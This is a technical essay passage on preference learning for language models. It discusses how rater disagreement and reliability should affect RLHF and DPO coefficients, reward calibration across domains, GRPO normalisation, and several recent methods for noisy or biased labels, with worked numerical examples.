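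### Should the policy keep the disagreement?

If raters disagree because their tastes differ, a policy that reproduces their odds gives each taste a share of the answers. Slocum and colleagues use the example of how best to reduce income inequality. Suppose a survey finds 55% support for raising the minimum wage, 20% for education and training, 15% for a universal basic income and 10% for lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference policy gives the four answers equally often, ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 makes each answer's probability proportional to the tenth power of its share, so the trained policy recommends raising the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

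The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, uses the separate weights a and b for entropy and cross-entropy introduced earlier. Suppose the reference policy gives tax cuts 70% and the other three answers 10% each. With a = b = 1, the matched policy, tax cuts still get 44%. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, tax cuts get 12% and the other three answers get 54%, 20% and 15%, close to the survey.

The optimal policy under this method is the ordinary DPO policy with each whole response's probability raised to the power b/a and then renormalised. This resembles sampling at a higher temperature, but ordinary temperature sampling adjusts one token at a time and soon damages the text. In one comparison, stories from a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 contained many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning with a/b = 2 gave similar variety with much less damage.

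Preserving spread in a policy's answers lowers average satisfaction even when disagreement is purely a matter of taste. Suppose 75% of users always prefer y1 and 25% always prefer y2. A policy that gives the answers in those proportions gives a user their preferred answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Always giving y1 would raise this to 75%. Proportional answers therefore need some other justification, such as fairness to the minority, the value of showing people a range of views, or the chance to ask again. A policy conditioned on the user's identity could give everyone their preferred answer without any spread.

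The case for preserving the raters' split is weakest where one answer is wrong. If a quarter of raters miss an arithmetic error in a dosage calculation, a policy that preserves their share gives the wrong dose a quarter of the time (assuming that π_ref gives both answers equally often). Even the raters who chose that answer didn't want a wrong dose. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some sharpening removes noise, much as a majority vote does, and this applies fully here. Whether a policy should preserve or sharpen a 3-to-1 split therefore depends on why the raters disagreed.

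### Asking the same rater twice

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that one comparison from each rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under some structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the mix of preferences.

The most direct test is to show a rater the same pair again after they have had enough time to forget their earlier choice. The table lists three explanations for a 75–25 split between y1 and y2.

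| Explanation | Two different raters agree | The same rater agrees twice | Raters who chose y2 choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses y1 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Half always choose y1 and half guess | 62.5% | 75% | 50% |
| 75% always choose y1 and 25% always choose y2 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |

If rater i chooses y1 with probability q_i, agreement within raters exceeds agreement between raters by twice the variance of q_i. If the difference is zero, the raters are interchangeable on this pair and their disagreement is noise. But a positive difference doesn't prove that tastes differ, because the difference is also positive in the second row, where the raters differ only in how careful they are.

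The last column is more informative. If everyone shares the same utilities and nobody has a negative κ, no rater chooses the worse response more than half the time, so at most half of those who chose y2 should choose it again. If clearly more than half do, some raters reliably prefer y2. Their preference could still be a shared mistake, such as the missed arithmetic error, so for factual questions a developer also needs someone to check the answer.

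In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each scored 60 images a second time. The rank correlation was 0.788 between the same person's two sets of scores and 0.673 between different people's scores. Dividing 0.673 by 0.788 roughly corrects for each person's own inconsistency and gives 0.85, so more than half of the apparent disagreement was probably noise, but some remained. There may be less room for taste in judging images than in judging a chatbot's advice.

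*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a small amount of repeat data for chatbot answers. Ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time: 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. By the same rough conversion as for agreement between raters, 68% agreement means choice odds of about 4 to 1.

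People in this study agreed with themselves 68% of the time, which is no higher than the agreement between different people that several RLHF projects report. This is only weak evidence that most disagreement in preference data is noise, because the tasks differed. Participants also judged answers that drew on their own personal information, so nobody else could judge the same pairs. A proper test would collect repeated judgments from the same person and independent judgments from different people on the same pairs.

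A rater who makes the same choice every time a question is repeated may still not be expressing the preference that developers wanted to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each could answer repeated questions consistently, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, so a developer should ask raters how they understood the question before deciding to preserve it.

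## Reliability that differs between domains and prompts

A single model may have to write code, give medical advice and tell stories. Raters might choose the better of two functions 90% of the time but split 60 to 40 between two openings for a story. Under the matching rule, one KL coefficient is enough for all these domains if the reward is a calibrated logit in each. Fiction then does not need a larger coefficient than code, even though raters are less consistent about it.

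### One coefficient for code and fiction

With such a reward, the two functions differ in reward by log 9, or 2.20, and the two openings by log 1.5, or 0.41. At β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds by 9 for the better function and by 1.5 for the more popular opening. The readers' lower consistency has already shrunk the reward gap for fiction. Raising β to 2 for fiction would count that lower consistency a second time and cut the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2.

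At β = 0.1, the factors are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, for the functions and 1.5^10, or about 58, for the openings. A policy that initially chose the two openings equally often now gives the less popular one less than 2% of the time, although 40% of readers preferred it. Few users would mind losing the worse function. A developer might want a small β for code and a β near 1 for fiction because variety is worth more in fiction, not because the raters are less reliable.

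The reward has to be calibrated in each domain, because errors in different domains can cancel out in the average. Suppose a reward model scores the two responses in every pair 1.10 apart, which predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring one 75% of the time. Half the pairs are code, where raters choose it 90% of the time, and half are fiction, where they choose it 60% of the time. The overall rate is 75%, so a calibration factor fitted to all the data is 1. Fitted separately, the factor is 2 for code and 0.37 for fiction, so the matched KL coefficients are 0.5 and 2.7.

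Annotators' habits can cause such errors. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, one vendor's annotators judged the general, science and coding prompts and mostly reported strong preferences. Another vendor's annotators judged the multilingual prompts and more often called a response only slightly better. According to the paper, this may be because the vendors train their annotators differently. A developer who turned these ratings into reward margins would get smaller margins for multilingual prompts, even if those annotators were just as sure which response was better.

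A developer can correct each domain's reward or its KL coefficient, and the best policy is the same either way. Training may still differ, because multiplying a domain's reward by its calibration factor also rescales that domain's gradients.

### What low agreement means

Experts agree more in some domains than in others. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.476 on science and technology, but only 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. If all pairs within a topic are equally hard, the earlier conversion gives choice odds of about 5.9 to 1 for law and 3.9 to 1 for the arts. This difference is much smaller than the difference between 90% and 60%.

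The paper attributes most of its model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs, but the agreement rate it cites can't show how much of the error comes from ambiguity. The model predicts choices with 65.7% accuracy, and the paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit. The limit is 71.4% only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and guess on the rest. If all pairs are equally hard, 71.4% agreement means that each expert picks the better report 83% of the time, and a model that always picked the better report would match an expert's choice just as often.

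A 60–40 split between two story openings could equally well come from careful readers (κ = 2.2) when one opening is better by 0.18 units or from careless readers (κ = 0.41) when it is better by a full unit.

If the readers are careful, the two openings are almost equally good, and more labels would add little. If they are careless, one opening is clearly better, and the developer should find better readers or collect more judgments, then move the policy further than 1.5 to 1. Raising β helps in neither case, because it shrinks a gap that is already small in the first and keeps the policy from reflecting a real difference in the second.

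Better judges can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose lay raters split 60–40 over two answers about a drug interaction, and the developer asks pharmacists to judge the same answers. If the pharmacists split 95–5, the lay raters were poor judges and the developer should replace their labels. If the pharmacists also split 60–40, the answers may be about equally good, or the best answer may depend on something the prompt leaves out.

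### Scaling every domain to the same spread

Developers often rescale rewards so that no domain dominates training. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a paper on choosing training prompts, calls this good practice in multitask reinforcement learning and recommends it for language models. *ReCal* (2026) applies it to a system that sends each query to one of several language models. It takes each response's advantage (roughly, how much better it scored than the alternatives), subtracts the dataset's average, and divides by the dataset's standard deviation.

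*ReCal* has no human raters, so this division loses no information about their consistency, but with a calibrated logit reward, the spread of the scores contains that information. In the table, each domain consists of one pair of responses that the policy gives equally often. After the division, the two responses score +1 and −1, so the gap is always 2.

| Domain | Raters choose the better response | Original gap | Gap after scaling | Shift at β = 1 | Calibration factor | Matched β |
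|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 2.20 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Medical advice | 75% | 1.10 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Fiction | 60% | 0.41 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.20 | 4.9 |

After scaling, each domain needs its own coefficient, equal to the inverse of its calibration factor. A larger β for fiction, which was a mistake with the original reward, is now correct because scaling has removed the correction that the reward contained. GRPO scales rewards separately for each prompt, so the matched coefficient varies even within a domain.

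A developer can't solve this by scaling down fiction rewards before the division. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant that multiplies the reward, so multiplying every fiction reward by 0.2 has no effect. In the paper's experiments with language-model agents, the normalisation amplified a small bonus for accurate predictions into advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9.

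The division also magnifies noise where responses are close in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in each prompt's estimated gradient, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the reward is equally noisy in both domains, the bound for the fiction pair in the table is about 29 times that for the code pair.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without the division. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on scores from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. Dropping the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate in creative writing on another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference in mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong.

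The paper's explanation is that when a prompt's responses are almost equally good, most of the spread in their scores is the reward model's error, and dividing the scores by that spread makes the error as large as real differences in quality on other prompts. The experiment supports keeping the reward's original scale, but it doesn't show that the scale was calibrated or that β should be 1.

A floor on the divisor is a partial remedy. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) uses one to keep small differences in efficiency from dominating once its phone-operating agent succeeds at most tasks. With a floor of 1, the fiction gap in the table would stay at 0.41 and the medical gap at 1.10, while the code gap would still shrink to 2.

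A more exact remedy is to divide the reward and the KL coefficient by the same number, which still balances the gradients across domains. For fiction, a coefficient of 1 becomes 1/0.20, or about 4.9, the matched value in the table.

### One number with two jobs in DPO

Adjusting for reliability without also changing the KL penalty is harder in DPO, because the same coefficient, b = βκ, is both the slope of the choice model and the KL coefficient (up to the scale of the raters' noise). The loss for a label is −log σ(bΔ), where the margin Δ is how much training has raised the log odds of the winning response over the losing one.

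At the optimum, a 3-to-1 preference multiplies the policy's odds by 3 when b = 1 and by 3^5, or 243, when b = 0.2.

Suppose a developer lowers b to 0.2 because the raters seem unreliable. This makes sense as a description of the raters, since noisy raters who still choose y1 three times in four must see a large difference. But the lower b also weakens the pull towards the reference policy, so the policy can move furthest on the labels the developer trusts least. Under the matching rule, β equals 1/κ and rises as κ falls, so the two changes cancel and b equals 1 for every rater, domain and prompt.

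The same problem appears during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has size

b σ(−bΔ).

At Δ = 0, this is 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.1 for b = 0.2, so the distrusted label has less influence, as intended. At Δ = 5, it is 0.007 for b = 1 and 0.054 for b = 0.2, so the distrusted label has eight times the influence of a trusted one. The two labels have equal influence at a margin of about 2.5, when training has multiplied the winner's odds by about 12.

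Another option is to leave b unchanged and multiply the whole loss by a weight. The table compares a lower b with a weight of 0.2 outside the logarithm. A negative margin means the policy has moved against the label.

| Treatment of the label | Δ = −5 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2.5 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted (b = 1) | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Lower slope (b = 0.2) | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
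| Weight of 0.2 outside (b = 1) | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The outside weight cuts the gradient to a fifth at every margin. If all the labels on a pair have the same weight, the best Δ for that pair doesn't change, but the pair has less influence on parameters it shares with other pairs. If labels on the same pair have different weights, the best Δ changes. For example, suppose three votes out of four go to y1, but the developer gives each of them a weight of 0.2 and the vote for y2 a weight of 1. The weighted vote is then 0.6 to 1, and training favours y2.

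### Coefficients that follow the reward gap

Two methods from 2024 vary DPO's coefficient with the size of the gap between the responses. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) based one of them, *β-DPO*, on an experiment with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept the original pairs as "low-gap" data and made "high-gap" data by replacing each losing response with one from a small fine-tuned model. Raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data, but a larger coefficient helped on the high-gap data.

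Their method therefore raises b when the gaps in a training batch are large:

b = b₀[1 + α(M − M₀)].

Here M is the batch's average implicit reward gap (b₀ times the margin Δ), M₀ is a running average of M, b₀ is usually 0.1, and α sets how strongly b responds. With α = 0.5, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets b = 0.15. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose gaps are close to the average.

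GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the varying coefficient, and 57.1% with both the varying coefficient and the filter. For the smallest model, the varying coefficient alone raised the win rate by only one percentage point.

The method changes b, and therefore both the slope of the choice model and the KL weight, but it does not measure the raters' reliability. It calculates the gap M from the policy and the reference model. These are identical when training starts, so every gap is then zero, however much the raters disagreed. The method also uses one b for all the pairs in a batch, so a doubtful label gets the same coefficient as a trustworthy one in the same batch. When Wu and colleagues gave each pair its own b, the results got worse.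 With 40% high-gap data, the win rate was 16.8%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary DPO and 34.9% for the batch version.

The second method comes from Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They train a reward model with a separate scale τ for each pair and minimise

−τ log σ(Δr/τ) + ρτ,

where Δr is the reward gap and ρ is a constant that controls how readily τ grows. Since τ appears both inside and outside the logarithm, the gradient with respect to Δr has size σ(−Δr/τ), which is 0.5 at a gap of zero whatever τ is. As the gap grows, the gradient fades quickly for a small τ and slowly for a large one.

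They prove that the best gap is τ times the log odds, and that τ takes its lower limit for ambiguous pairs and its upper limit for clear ones. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 5, and ρ separates ambiguous pairs from clear ones at an 80% choice rate. A pair that raters split 75–25 then gets a gap of 0.11 instead of its log odds of 1.10, and a 90–10 pair gets 11 instead of 2.20. At β = 1, the policy's odds shift by factors of 1.1 and 59,049 instead of 3 and 9. No single β can restore both of the original factors.

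In three simulated robot tasks, the method raised the best policy's return by 6% to 28%, while the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences barely changed. The labels came from the true rewards, so this test involved no human unreliability. For dialogue with Llama-2 7B, a variant of the method raised the win rate over the starting model from 53.4% to 56.0%, as judged by Claude 2.

The reward-model version of the method changes the choice model but not the KL weight. The DPO version changes both because it merges τ with the KL coefficient. The learned τ contains some information about people, since it rose with labellers' stated confidence in a summarisation dataset. But confidence may reflect a large difference between two summaries as easily as a careful labeller. In practice, the method also chooses τ from the model's current gap rather than from repeated human choices.

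The two methods adjust DPO in opposite directions. In the DPO version of Hong and colleagues' method, b is 1/τ, so a clear preference gets a smaller b. In Wu and colleagues' method, a pair that the model already separates easily raises b. The models and judges differed between the two sets of tests, and the factor of τ outside the logarithm complicates the comparison. But both methods beat ordinary DPO in their own tests, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that a coefficient tracks reliability.

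More recent methods also vary the coefficient for reasons unrelated to rater reliability. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate coefficients for the winning and losing responses to balance the gradients on their probabilities. It sets these coefficients from the models' probabilities, without using data on how often raters agree. Its best run had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for the best DPO run, each with a standard error of about 1.8 points.

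### Estimating which labels are wrong

A different approach is to model how a label might have gone wrong and leave b unchanged. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that raters first choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that some later error then reverses the label with probability ε. If the original choice probability is p, the recorded rate is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

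The software fault described earlier replaced half the labels with coin flips. Half of those flips agree with the original label, so a quarter of all labels change and ε is 0.25. A recorded rate of 70% then implies an original rate of 90%. At b = 1, training on the corrected model shifts the policy's odds by a factor of 9 instead of 2.3.

The gradient also avoids the problem with a lower slope. With b = 1 and ε = 0.4, its size is 0.1 at Δ = 0, the same as for the distrusted labels in the earlier table. It falls to 0.002 at Δ = 5 and 0.003 at Δ = −5. A doubtful label therefore has little influence once the policy strongly agrees or disagrees with it. If ε is above one half, the gradient reverses and training favors the response labeled as the loser.

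Xu and colleagues predict ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and the policy's current reward margin. They tested the method on two datasets after reversing up to 40% of the labels, which they chose with a randomly initialised model of these same features. In these tests, the method could use only the length features, so it couldn't just copy the model that chose the labels.

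When 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset were reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with their method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. Its win rate over the starting model was 69.8%, compared with 64.4% for DPO. With no labels reversed, its ranking accuracy was still higher (73.1% compared with 68.2%), but its win rate was about the same as DPO's (66.9% compared with 67.0%).

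This method changes only the choice model, and it comes closer to measuring reliability than either method from 2024. In the simulations, its estimates of ε closely matched the true reversal rates. Its estimates are less certain with real raters, because a recorded rate of 70% could come from a strong preference with many errors or a mild preference with none. The method relies on the features to distinguish these cases. One of those features is the policy's margin, so the method may mistake a minority taste for an error because it conflicts with the policy's ranking.

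Horter and colleagues also change only the choice model, but they lower the rationality κ of individual labels where a language model detects cognitive bias. They use

κ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where D is the estimated probability that the chosen response reflects a bias. In their larger experiment, k is 30 and θ is 0.4, so κ is 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. This κ goes inside the sigmoid of the reward model's loss. The KL coefficient stays at 0.04 throughout.

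The larger experiment used questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Each question had three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the correct answer, to imitate raters who usually fall for the bias. A reward model based on Mistral-7B was trained on these labels and then used to train a policy with GRPO. The policy chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model. With κ fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the trained policy was correct less than 2% of the time.

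The choice model explains why every fixed value failed. If all four labels have the same κ, the reward gap in favour of the biased answer is log 3 divided by κ. Changing κ alters the size of the gap but can't change which answer has the higher reward. For the correct answer to win, the one label favouring it needs a κ more than three times that of each biased label.

The same reasoning applies to reliability estimates that depend only on the prompt. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) proposed replacing the constant κ with a function of the situation, which for a language model could be the prompt. Horter and colleagues tried a version of this on a smaller dataset of 205 questions. The policy was correct 9.4% of the time when κ depended only on the question, about the same as with κ = 1 (9.9%), compared with 54.6% when κ depended on the chosen response. A single coefficient for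 all medical questions would likewise leave the policy favoring the majority's answer wherever most raters are mistaken.

For each label, Horter and colleagues' method measures something closer to the correctness of the answer than to the consistency of the rater. They chose k and θ to separate correct from biased answers on validation data. The method worked where the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected best, and by no more than one point for the four on which it was close to guessing.

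A weight outside the logarithm would reverse the ranking under the same three-to-one condition, so the experiment doesn't show that rationality is the best place for the correction. If all four labels favour the biased answer, the reward model will still score it higher at any positive κ, and the developer has to change the labels. Changing them is reasonable for a question with a known answer, such as the Linda problem, but when readers compare two openings to a story, a judge that overrules them may only be replacing their taste with its own.
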